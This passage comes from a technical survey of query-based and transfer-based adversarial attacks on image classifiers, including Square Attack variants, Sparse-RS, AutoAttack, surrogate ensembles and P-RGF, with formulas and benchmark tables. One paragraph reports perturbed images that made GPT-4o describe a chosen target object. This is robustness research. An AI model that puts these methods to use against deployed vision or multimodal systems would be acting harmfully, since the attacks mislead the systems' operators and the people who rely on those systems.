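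The square's side length and color are discrete choices, so training uses smoothed versions that gradients can pass through, though the finished attack needs no gradients.

The learned controllers apply the same search strategy to a new victim, whereas a transfer attack reuses a perturbation. The controllers' only inputs are the query number and the success rates, with no information about the image, the classes or the surrogate's gradients. The same weights therefore work on larger images and with 1,000 classes instead of ten, and the training model need not make the same errors as the victim. The attacker still needs a model and some data once, before the first query, so Suya and colleagues list the method among attacks that use auxiliary data.

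The table shows how many percentage points further Meta Square Attack lowered robust accuracy on the 16 CIFAR-10 models than whichever hand-set schedule did better.

| Query budget | Mean gain | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

At small budgets, Meta Square Attack needs about half as many queries as hand-set schedules to reach similar robust accuracy. On all 16 models, its robust accuracy after 500 queries was within one point of the best hand-set result after 1,000.

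The advantage almost disappears by 5,000 queries. The controllers are then far outside their training range, since the rescaled query number never exceeded 0.26 in training and reaches 1 at query 5,000. Training on longer attacks might help, but Yatsura and colleagues didn't test this. Under an ℓ2 bound, with a separately trained size controller, the gain over the better hand-set schedule instead grew on two CIFAR-10 models, from 0.5 and 1.1 points at 500 queries to 1.8 and 1.7 points at 5,000.

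Nearly all the ℓ∞ gain at small budgets comes from the size controller. On one model, it lowered robust accuracy at 500 queries from 80.0% to 76.9%. Adding the tint controller made no further difference at 500 queries, but lowered robust accuracy by another 0.8 points at 2,500. The size controller shrinks the squares more slowly when many proposals succeed, which makes sense because large changes are still succeeding. In the one attack that Yatsura and colleagues examined in detail, the tint controller drew black and white about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% under uniform sampling.

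Meta Square Attack improved most on Square Attack in targeted attacks on undefended ImageNet models. With 2,500 queries on ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05, 62.5% of all images were classified correctly at the start and not moved to the target class by Square Attack. With Meta Square Attack, this share fell to 27.8%. Since the network initially classified 77.3% of the images correctly, the success rate on those images rose from about 19% to 64%. The gain was smaller on Inception v3, where the share of images that resisted the attack fell from 70.9% to 60.1%.

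Part of this gain comes from a weak baseline. The hand-set targeted schedule starts at p = 0.01, which Andriushchenko and colleagues used with a budget of 100,000 queries. With a budget of 2,500, its squares are six pixels wide after 250 queries and one pixel wide after 2,000. The comparison did not include AutoAttack's larger squares. Hand-set values are still used. For example, *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) lists a starting p of 0.05 for Square Attack.

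Meta Square Attack still changes one square per query. Wang found that changing several at once takes more queries on all three ImageNet networks. With 16 squares, the average number of queries rose from 78 to 194 on ResNet-50 and from 32 to 78 on VGG-16-BN. The failure rate on Inception v3 was 0.4% with one square, 0.3% with two and 0.9% with 16. Using more squares probably takes more queries because the attack gets only one reply for all of them, so it discards a helpful square whenever the others do more harm than it does good.

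### Few pixels, patches and frames

An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 bound lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. A sparse attack can change pixels completely, but only a few of them, so the limit is on the ℓ0 norm, which here counts the changed pixels. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adapted random search to this setting. Gradient methods handle the ℓ0 limit badly because the choice of pixels is discrete, while random search only needs a way to draw candidates within the limit.

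To change at most k pixels, the attack picks k at random and sets each to one of the eight extreme colours, in which every channel is 0 or 1. At each step it restores some of these pixels to their original values, sets the same number of new pixels to random extreme colours and queries the victim. It keeps the swap if the margin loss falls. With k = 50 it swaps seven or eight pixels per step at first and one at the end, and the schedule again scales with the budget.

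Croce and colleagues compared this with PGD₀, a gradient attack for the same constraint, which has to estimate its gradients from queries. The budget was 10,000 queries, and failed images count as 10,000 in the averages and medians.

| Victim | Pixels | Sparse-RS: success | Average / median queries | PGD₀: success | Average / median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16-BN | 50 | 97.6% | 737 / 88 | 49.1% | 5,563 / 10,000 |
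| VGG-16-BN | 150 | 100% | 171 / 25 | 68.1% | 3,447 / 42 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 94.6% | 1,176 / 150 | 38.0% | 6,458 / 10,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 150 | 100% | 359 / 49 | 59.4% | 4,263 / 240 |

By changing 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a 224 × 224 image, Sparse-RS made VGG-16-BN misclassify 98.2% of images. White-box PGD₀ reached 87.0%, even though it could use exact gradients.

Croce and colleagues also explain, for a linear classifier with d yes-or-no features, why so few queries can be enough. Measuring the effect of every feature takes about d queries. But the attacker doesn't need the k best features, only k good ones. If any k of the m most useful features will do, and the search swaps one feature at a time, the expected number of queries is

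E[t_k] = (d − k)·k · Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} 1/((k − i)(m − i)) < (d − k)·k·(ln k + 2)/(m − k).

Each term is the expected number of queries needed to replace a poor feature with a good one when i good ones are already in place. For an ImageNet picture with d = 150,528 colour values, k = 150 and m = d/10, the bound is about 10,600 queries, or 7% of d. Neural networks are not linear, so the calculation is only a rough guide for them.

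An adversarial patch attack can change any pixel inside a small square of the image but none outside it, so the search has to find both a position and a pattern. In untargeted attacks, Patch-RS, the patch version of Sparse-RS, updates the pattern four times for each attempt to move the patch. With a 20 × 20 patch, which covers 0.8% of the image, it fooled VGG-16-BN on 87.8% of images and ResNet-50 on 79.5%, using an average of 2,160 and 2,808 queries. Unmodified Square Attack updates inside the patch did almost as well, at 85.6% and 78.5%. Sparse-RS also covers frames, where the attacker changes only a thin border of the image.

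A universal patch has to work on any image, so the attacker can reuse it without further queries. Croce and colleagues searched for 50 × 50 patches that push VGG-16-BN towards a chosen class. The success rate was 72.9% with Square Attack updates and 70.8% with Patch-RS. Patches built on a ResNet surrogate and transferred directly reached at most 3.3%.

BruSLe, a 2024 attack that changes few pixels, is newer than Sparse-RS. It uses Bayesian methods to learn which pixels matter, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes it as the state of the art.

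### When the victim returns only the top scores

An untargeted attack can often run unchanged with top-k scores, because the correct class stays at the top until the attack succeeds. In a targeted attack, the target class may not be among the returned scores, so the attack has no target score to improve. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to this case with an idea from NES. The search starts from an image of the target class, so that the target's score is visible, and then moves gradually towards the original picture while keeping the target in the top k.

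NES reduces the perturbation whenever the loss passes a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold worked badly for Square Attack, so Suya and colleagues started with a threshold of 1 and halved it whenever ten steps in a row failed to produce a useful smaller perturbation.

Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks of up to 100,000 queries, with only the top class and its score visible. The adapted Square Attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew, and passed 30% success. But SignFlip, a decision-based attack that uses only the predicted label, beat the adapted Square Attack at most query counts. An attacker who sees scores can always ignore them, so a top-k attack that loses to a label-only attack is making poor use of the scores. Suya and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and their survey found only one earlier attack designed for top-k scores.

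### AutoAttack

The square schedule in AutoAttack belongs to a suite whose purpose is coverage. Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings, so that testers don't have to tune anything:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size;
- APGD with a different loss, aimed at each of nine wrong classes;
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also aimed at nine classes;
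- Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For 48 of 49 defended models, this test gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points.

The attacks fail on different models. When a classifier gives almost all the probability to one class, the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero in floating-point arithmetic. The second APGD loss avoids this by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. On one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD left 89.48% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the second loss.

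Another defence made the classifier's output jump discontinuously. FAB broke no images, the two APGD versions left 39.99% and 32.34% of images correctly classified, and Square Attack left 20.44%. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, Square Attack lowered this to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. It was also the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models.

Square Attack adds little on most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. On one of them, the targeted APGD attack alone left 59.54% accuracy, and all four attacks in AutoAttack together left 59.53%. Some defences add randomness to the classifier, so a single reply is unreliable. For these, Croce and Hein accepted a square only if it improved the average loss over 20 queries, so 1,000 steps took 20,000 queries.

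RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) proposed choosing the set of attacks automatically instead of by hand, aiming for a high success rate in few steps.

A set like this makes the robustness estimate more reliable, but it doesn't save queries. Three of the four attacks need the model's gradients, so an outside attacker can't run them on the victim. Even with black-box attacks only, the queries add up because each attack starts from scratch. Suppose attack A would never break a certain image and attack B would break it in 50 queries. With a limit of 5,000 queries per attack, running A and then B takes 5,050 queries. Alternating between them takes about 100, which is still twice what B needs alone. To save queries, a pool has to use each reply to inform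 all its attackers, or identify early which attacker suits the image, as QueryNet tries to do by choosing each query from a pool that includes Square+, a variant of Square Attack.

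## Transfer attacks alone: few queries, uncertain success

A pool of query attacks needs queries to learn which attack suits an image. A transfer attack avoids these queries by searching on surrogate models, where the attacker can compute as many gradients as time allows. Sending the finished image to the target model takes one query, but the attacker can't tell beforehand whether it will work.

### Building the image on a surrogate

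The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

x̂ = Π(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(f(x), y))).

Here f is the surrogate, y is the correct class, and Π clips the result to a valid image within ε of the original. J is the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the surrogate gives the correct class less probability. The attacker therefore tries to raise J, whereas a query attack lowers the margin loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each slope, so a colour value with a slope of 0.003 and one with a slope of 0.00001 both move by the full ε, each in the direction that raises the loss.

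The iterated version, I-FGSM, is a form of projected gradient descent with T equal steps:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(f(x_t), y))), with α = ε/T.

This is much stronger against the surrogate but usually weaker against other networks, because the perturbation overfits to details of the surrogate that the others don't share.

Two common remedies make the gradient less specific to the surrogate. The momentum version, MI-FGSM, follows a running sum of gradients,

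g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇ₓ J / ‖∇ₓ J‖₁,

and steps along the sign of g_{t+1}. Directions that recur from step to step build up in the sum, and those that keep flipping cancel. Input variation changes the picture before each gradient is computed. In the diverse inputs method (DIM), the attacker resizes it at random and pads it back to a fixed size, so the perturbation can't rely on exact pixel positions.

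Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. The table gives the share of 1,000 images that each network misclassified when ResNet-50 was the only surrogate, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and the others are convolutional networks.

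| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| DIM with momentum | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, had the highest average in the benchmark. Many of the newer attacks succeed partly because they compute gradients for many altered copies of the image at every step. Some newer attacks did worse than older ones that had been left out of the original comparisons.

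These rates count every wrong answer, including any the victim would have given on the original image. Against one adversarially trained victim, FGSM scored 40.0% and I-FGSM 39.7%, but the victim would probably have made most of those errors without the attack.

### A joint loss over several surrogates

An attacker with n surrogates can look for one perturbation that fools all of them, by solving

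maximize (1/n) Σ_{i=1}^{n} J(f_i(x̂), y) subject to ‖x̂ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε.

For a targeted attack, the attacker minimizes the same average with the target class in place of y. In a common variant, the attacker averages the surrogates' raw scores and computes one loss from the result.

An image can have a high average loss across the surrogates without fooling all of them. An image with losses of 8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on four surrogates averages about 2.1, slightly more than an image with a loss of 2 on each, but the second image is much more likely to fool a fifth network. Some attacks therefore weight the surrogates unequally, and BASES uses the victim's outputs to search for good weights.

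Using more surrogates helps a great deal, even when they are weighted equally. When Wang and colleagues ran the momentum attack on four convolutional networks instead of ResNet-50 alone, its success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

### Why errors transfer

When an attack takes a small step, the change in the victim's loss depends on how well the surrogate's gradient g_s agrees with the victim's gradient g_v. An FGSM step computed on the surrogate changes the victim's loss by about ε · ⟨sign(g_s), g_v⟩. Suppose all the components of g_v have the same size and the signs agree on 60% of them. The other 40% lower the loss, so the step raises it by only 20% as much as an FGSM step computed from the victim's own gradient would. In the Bandits paper's experiment with partly random signs, that much agreement was enough to fool the classifier on most images.

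Real networks agree far less than this. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.006 between the gradients of three surrogates at the same step. The signs of the gradients were just as dissimilar, so they agreed on about 50.3% of the components. A slight agreement can add up over 150,000 colour values, but gradient similarity at a single point doesn't seem to fully explain why attacks transfer.

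*RobustBlack* lists several other factors that affect transfer. One is the smoothness of the loss, since even a well-aligned direction soon stops being useful when the loss is jagged. Another is that networks learn patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. Two networks trained on the same photographs will learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that imitates one of these patterns can fool both networks.

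*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tests a more specific version of this idea. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but the features then overlap, and an attack on one disturbs others. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, up to a rotation, their best attack directions are provably identical. In the experiments, correlations in the training data determined how similar the arrangements were. Attacks transferred 98% of the time between the most similar networks, 33% at an intermediate level of similarity and 5% when the data had no such correlations.

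### What lowers the rate

**Architecture.** In the table above, every attack did worse on the two transformer victims than on the two convolutional ones. Success also varies among convolutional networks. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) built targeted examples on DenseNet-121. The best attack reached the target class in 77.1% of attempts against DenseNet-201, a larger network of the same family, but in only 24.4% against MobileNet-v2.

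**Training data.** Most experiments use surrogates and victims trained on the same ImageNet images. Suya and colleagues cite evidence that success falls considerably without this overlap. If the two models also have different classes, the attacker must match surrogate labels to victim labels. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that the importance of each factor depends on the attack. One attack transferred best between detectors with the same underlying network, and another between detectors that shared pretraining and training data.

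**Adversarial training.** *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) evaluates nine transfer attacks across 181 models. On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255, attacks built on undefended surrogates lowered accuracy by an average of 33.2 percentage points for undefended victims but only 1.7 for defended ones. Attacks built on defended surrogates lowered the accuracy of defended victims by about four points.

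Studies disagree on which kind of surrogate works best against an ordinary victim. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained four architectures both adversarially and normally, then used them to attack larger networks with ε = 16/255. Ordinary victims kept 26.6% accuracy when the surrogates were adversarially trained and 32.9% when they weren't, so the robust surrogates produced stronger attacks. Fenaux and colleagues found that robust surrogates did worse, lowering the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet victims by only five to eight points. The bound was four times as large in the first study, which may explain the difference if perturbations from robust networks need to be larger to take effect.

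Basic transfer attacks cause errors far more often than they produce a chosen class. Inkawhich and colleagues ran 75,000 attacks for each pair of networks with ε = 16/255. A standard momentum attack caused an error on 41% to 59% of attempts but produced the chosen class on only 0.1% to 5.5%. Their own attack did much better by making the image resemble the target class at several layers inside the surrogate as well as at its output. Wang and colleagues tested a basic ensemble attack with four convolutional surrogates. In ten steps it caused errors on 32.2% of images on ViT and 65.3% on Swin, but in 300 steps it reached the target class on 0.0% and 0.9%. The best single-surrogate attack in their targeted tests, L2T, chooses a new combination of image transformations at each step and succeeded on 41.5% of images on ViT and 84.3% on Swin.

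### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Researchers have usually used fewer than five surrogates, because each one adds a gradient computation to every step. Yang and colleagues collected 20 pretrained networks from eight families as surrogates and attacked eight other models: two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defended models. All the models classified the 1,000 test images correctly beforehand, so the success rates count only errors the attacks caused. The attacks were untargeted, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps. The table gives the average success over the eight victims.

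| Surrogates used | Gradients per step | With momentum | With input variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same 4 at every step | 4 | 72.6% | 86.5% |
| 4 drawn at random from 20 at each step | 4 | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| all 20 at every step | 20 | 93.2% | 96.8% |

Drawing four new surrogates from the set of 20 at each step gives most of the benefit of using all 20, with a fifth of the computation. A given network has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of never being drawn in ten steps, so an attack uses about 18 of the 20 networks on average. With momentum alone, success on the transformer ViT-B rose from 54.7% with four fixed surrogates to 77.3% with random draws and 85.5% with all 20. The gains shrank as the ensemble grew.

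The variety of surrogates matters as well as their number. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for combining surrogates with different weaknesses, since near-copies add little information about an unknown victim. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this argument. Ghost Networks, which builds its ensemble from altered copies of a surrogate, succeeded on 18.2% of images against ViT, compared with 32.2% for the ensemble of four different networks. But the most successful ensemble attack on ViT, at 53.7%, also sampled variants of its surrogates, so how the attacker creates the variants matters too.

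Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 surrogates in the harder targeted setting, with ε = 8/255, 100 images and five target classes. They attacked seven classifiers that weren't in the ensemble and found that the success rate followed

success = α · log n + C,

where n is the number of surrogates and α and C depend on the victim and the target class. Each doubling of n therefore adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 to 64 surrogates helps as much as going from one to two. The rule has to break down before success reaches 100%. In untargeted attacks, success reached 100% so easily that Liu and colleagues had to reduce ε to 2/255 to see the trend.

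They also prove that if the surrogates are drawn at random from the same population as the victim, the extra loss from having only n of them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Real collections of downloaded models don't meet that condition, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so only the measurements support the logarithmic rule.

Simply adding surrogates to the momentum attack worked less well. The gradients of ordinary networks point in such different directions that their average shrank towards zero as n grew, and the optimization stalled. The logarithmic trend appeared only with methods that reduce this conflict, for example by favouring directions where the surrogates' gradients agree.

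Liu and colleagues also attacked commercial AI systems from 2024 that describe pictures in words and whose training data is undisclosed. Their surrogates were 12 open models from the CLIP family, which learn to match images with captions. With ε = 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned a cat in its descriptions of 99% of the altered pictures when the target was "cat", and a car in 52% when the target was "car". At 8/255 the two rates fell to 58% and 22%. A mention anywhere in the description counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than a particular top label from a classifier.

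### Running time and when to stop

Papers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, often ten for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones. Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares about the success rate within the available time, and that the time per step varies greatly between attacks. They ran 11 attacks in the targeted setting on an ensemble of four surrogates, using 100 images and ε = 16/255, and tested the resulting images on DenseNet-201. Each attack had 30 minutes per batch of five images, or about six minutes per image, which is roughly how long 10,000 queries would take under Google Cloud's rate limit.

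Longer runs changed the ranking. MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with input variation, succeeded on fewer than 20% of images after the usual 40 steps and on nearly 80% after a longer run. That longer run still took less time than 40 steps of Admix-FGSM, which mixes small parts of other images into the input. With the same number of steps, MIDI-FGSM looked slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better when both had the same time. Another attack's success rate rose from about 75% to about 85% with longer runs.

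Running the attack for longer doesn't always help, and the attacker can't tell from the surrogates when to stop. Success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the victim was still low, so stopping then would have lost most of the gain. In the targeted test, the surrogate loss kept improving after success on the victim had levelled off, somewhere between 500 and 750 seconds. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, success peaked after about ten steps, although the surrogate loss improved until the end of the run.

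An attacker can partly get around this by treating one local model as a practice victim. Inkawhich and colleagues chose which layers to attack this way, and the choice carried over to other victims, but they didn't use the method to decide when to stop.

### One query compared with hundreds

Square Attack succeeded on 99.7% of images against Inception v3, with an average of 197 queries at ε = 0.05. The transfer attacks from ResNet-50 used one query each at a slightly larger bound, 0.063, and their success rates ranged from 17.7% for I-FGSM to 98.7% for OPS. The best transfer attack comes close to Square Attack with far fewer queries, given a generous bound and a surrogate trained on the same data. A weak transfer attack may not beat the stripes Square Attack starts with. Those stripes alone fooled VGG-16-BN on at least half the images, while I-FGSM from ResNet-50 fooled the closely related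 VGG-16 on 36.5%.

Under a tighter bound, Square Attack can compensate by using more queries, while a transfer attack fails more often. At 4/255, Square Attack needed about five times as many queries on Inception v3 but still succeeded on 94.6% of images. In experiments by Fenaux and colleagues at the same bound, the transfer attack OPS lowered the accuracy of undefended ImageNet models from 75.8% to 32.0%. Sending a failed transfer image again doesn't help, because the model returns the same answer.

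The attacker could build and send several different adversarial images. If each had a 60% chance of success and the failures were independent, at least one of three would succeed 94% of the time. The failures are unlikely to be independent when the same surrogates produced all three images, because when one fails, the next often fails too. To raise the success rate much further, the attacker has to use the victim's scores to decide what to send next.

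## Surrogate gradients as search directions: P-RGF, LeBA and GFCS

In a transfer attack, a misleading surrogate gradient produces a poor adversarial image. An attacker who can query the victim can instead test the surrogate's gradient with a query or two and drop it if the scores don't improve. The main attacks of this kind differ in how much they rely on the surrogate and in what they do when it is wrong. Those that rely on it least start from ordinary gradient estimation and use the surrogate only to choose better probes.

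### Random gradient-free estimation

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, start from an estimator called random gradient-free estimation, or RGF, which works much like NES. The attacker draws q random directions u_i of length 1, moves the image a short distance σ along each of them, and measures how much the victim's loss changes. The estimate is the average of the directions, weighted by the measured slopes:

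ĝ = (1/q) Σ_{i=1}^{q} [f(x + σu_i) − f(x)] / σ · u_i.

Here f is the cross-entropy loss, which the attacker wants to raise. In the average, a direction that raises the loss gets a positive weight, one that lowers it gets a negative weight, and one that leaves it unchanged gets zero weight. All the probes share the query for f(x), so an estimate takes q + 1 queries. The attacker then takes one step of projected gradient descent, using ĝ in place of the true gradient, and repeats the process.

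With D colour values and q probes, the cosine similarity between this estimate and the true gradient is about √(q/(D + q − 1)). For Inception v3, where D is 268,203, 50 probes give a cosine of 0.0137. Reaching 0.1 would take about 2,700 probes, so a surrogate can be useful even if its gradient is only slightly similar to the true one.

### Tilting the probes toward the surrogate

Cheng and colleagues' attack, P-RGF (prior-guided RGF), keeps the estimator and changes how it draws the directions. Each probe becomes

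u_i = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r_i,

where v is the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1, and r_i is a random direction at right angles to v. The coefficient λ is the share of the probe's squared length that lies along v. At λ = 1 every probe is the surrogate's gradient, and at λ = 1/D the probes are as random as in plain RGF.

The best λ depends on α, the cosine similarity between v and the victim's gradient. If α is negative, the attack reverses v, so α is never below zero. Since the attack uses only the direction of the estimate, Cheng and colleagues look for the λ that brings it closest to the true gradient after the best possible rescaling. This amounts to maximizing

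F(λ) = a² / [(1 − 1/q) · b + a/q],

with a = λα² + (1 − λ)(1 − α²)/(D − 1) and b = λ²α² + (1 − λ)²(1 − α²)/(D − 1)².

F behaves like a squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient. The quantity a is the average squared overlap of one probe with the gradient's direction, and b is the squared length of the estimate that infinitely many probes would give, counting the gradient's own length as 1. The best coefficient, λ*, then takes one of three forms:

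- λ* = 0 if α² ≤ 1/(D + 2q − 2);
- λ* = (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1) if α² lies between the two limits;
- λ* = 1 if α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2).

When α is below the lower limit, the surrogate's gradient is no better than a random direction, and the attack samples its probes without it. When α is above the upper limit, the attack uses v as the estimate and skips the q probes. Between the limits, λ* rises with α. If v is better than a random direction, λ* falls as q grows, because more probes give more information about the gradient without the surrogate.

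### Estimating the agreement from queries

The attacker can't compute α directly, because it involves the victim's gradient. But α is the slope of the victim's loss along v divided by the length of the gradient, and both can be estimated cheaply. The slope takes one extra query, at x + σv. For the length, the attacker measures the slopes s_1 to s_S along S random directions and computes

‖∇f‖ ≈ √((D/S) · Σ s_i²).

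The gradient's length can be estimated from random directions because the squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction averages exactly 1/D. Cheng and colleagues use S = 10 random directions and repeat the estimate only every ten steps, since the length changes slowly.

If, on Inception v3 with q = 50, the ten random slopes have a root mean square of 0.20 and the slope along the surrogate's gradient v is 1.04, the target gradient's length is about √D × 0.20 ≈ 518 × 0.20 = 103.6, and α is 1.04/103.6, or about 0.01. This lies between the two limits for α, 0.0019 and 0.0192, so the middle formula applies and gives λ* ≈ 25.8/1,961 ≈ 0.013. Each probe is 0.115 times v plus 0.993 times a random direction.

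The formula for F shows what the tilt is worth in this example:

| Probes | λ | Cosine with the victim's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| surrogate's gradient alone | 1 | 0.0100 |
| heavily tilted | 0.5 | 0.0103 |
| moderately tilted | 0.05 | 0.0132 |
| random | 1/D | 0.0137 |
| best tilt | 0.013 | 0.0146 |

A slight tilt is enough because all 50 probes have the same component along v, which adds up in the average while the random parts largely cancel. A tilt of 0.05 already gives a worse estimate than purely random probes.

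The surrogate saves only about seven queries per step here, minus those spent estimating α, because plain RGF would reach a cosine of 0.0146 with 57 probes. At the upper limit of 0.0192, however, the surrogate's gradient is as accurate as 99 random probes, and the attack uses it with almost no queries. The attack ignores the surrogate's direction unless the loss is steeper along it than along a typical random direction, and relies on it entirely once the loss is about ten times as steep. Most of the savings therefore probably come from steps at which the attack skips the probes.

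### P-RGF's query counts

Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a budget of 10,000 queries. The ℓ2 bound was √(0.001·D), or 16.4 for Inception v3, more than three times the bound of 5 in the Square Attack paper. A perturbation of that size can change every colour value by about 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

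| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,718 (95.5%) | 1,081 (98.7%) | 969 (98.4%) |
| Bandits | 874 (97.2%) | 278 (94.9%) | 512 (96.8%) |
| RGF | 1,309 (97.7%) | 749 (99.8%) | 673 (99.6%) |
| P-RGF, λ fixed at 0.05 | 1,021 (97.8%) | 624 (99.7%) | 511 (99.3%) |
| P-RGF, λ* | 745 (98.1%) | 331 (99.6%) | 265 (99.6%) |
| P-RGF, λ*, coarse grid | 649 (99.1%) | 250 (99.8%) | 232 (99.6%) |

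Using λ* cuts RGF's queries by 43% to 61%. The version in the last row also draws the random part of each probe on a grid of 50 × 50 pixels and scales it up, which exploits the same regularity among neighbouring pixels as Bandits. The savings from the two kinds of prior knowledge are at least partly independent.

The average λ* fell as the attacks went on because the surrogate's gradient aligned less and less with the victim's, which is a good reason to keep measuring α instead of fixing the tilt in advance. Cheng and colleagues also tried a simpler method, a weighted average of v and an ordinary RGF estimate. It did slightly better than P-RGF in this test, with 735, 320 and 250 queries, so the tilted sampling may matter less than knowing how far to trust the surrogate.

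Under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, P-RGF with the coarse grid averaged 812 queries on Inception v3 and 388 on ResNet-50. This is four to five times as many as Square Attack needed without a surrogate, although the two attacks were tested on different images. Fixing λ at 0.5 gave worse results than plain RGF, which ignores the surrogate. On Inception v3, the fixed λ succeeded on 85.4% of images, compared with 94.4% for plain RGF, and used about as many queries.

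### A better surrogate direction

P-RGF uses the surrogate's plain gradient as v, but v could be any direction that a transfer attack produces. Inkawhich and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks at ε = 16/255, using either the standard momentum attack or their own multi-layer attack. Each attack ran for ten steps on the surrogate alone, then for five steps in which P-RGF used the attack's direction as the prior. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the target class, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

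| Queries | DenseNet-121, momentum | DenseNet-121, multi-layer | MobileNet-v2, momentum | MobileNet-v2, multi-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 57.9% | 0.1% | 22.9% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 70.5% | 2.1% | 35.5% |
| 500 | 7.5% | 81.2% | 4.2% | 56.8% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 87.3% | 6.9% | 71.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.9% | 92.9% | 12.3% | 85.5% |

The better prior gives a higher success rate before any queries and also gains more from them. On MobileNet-v2, 2,000 queries raised the success rate by 63 percentage points with the multi-layer attack and by 12 with the momentum attack. After those queries, the momentum version succeeded less often than the multi-layer attack did with no queries. The multi-layer attack supplies both a better starting image and better search directions, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

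### Varied directions from the surrogate's outputs

P-RGF takes one suggestion per step from its surrogate. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, take many, with a method called output diversified sampling, or ODS. It draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and computes the direction in which the weighted sum of the surrogate's scores rises fastest:

d = ∇ₓ(wᵀg(x)) / ‖∇ₓ(wᵀg(x))‖₂,

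where g(x) is the list of the surrogate's scores and w the list of weights. With three classes and weights of −0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the direction mainly lowers the score of the first class and raises that of the second. A new draw of weights gives a different direction.

Random pixel noise usually changes a classifier's scores only slightly, so the attacker learns little from a random probe. Tashiro and colleagues probed a ResNet-50 victim and found that the average distance between its scores for different probes was 0.79 with ODS directions from a VGG-19 surrogate and 0.07 with Gaussian noise. The surrogate has to be trained, since networks with random weights did not produce this variety in scores.

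ODS also shrinks the search space. With 1,000 classes, its possible directions at a given image span at most 1,000 dimensions, instead of 268,203. Fifty probes spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions would recover the part of the gradient inside that space with a cosine of about 0.22. ODS cannot recover any part of the victim's gradient outside the space, so it depends on the surrogate and the victim responding to similar features.

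ODS-RGF uses these directions as the probes in the RGF formula, then measures and averages the slopes as before. Tashiro and colleagues compared it with RGF and P-RGF on 300 images, with ResNet-50 as the victim, ResNet-34 as the only surrogate and ten probes per estimate. The table gives average queries and success rates.

| Attack type | RGF | P-RGF | ODS-RGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, untargeted | 633 (100%) | 211 (100%) | 133 (100%) |
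| ℓ2, targeted | 3,141 (99.3%) | 2,296 (97.0%) | 1,043 (99.3%) |
| ℓ∞, untargeted | 520 (97.0%) | 88 (99.7%) | 74 (100%) |
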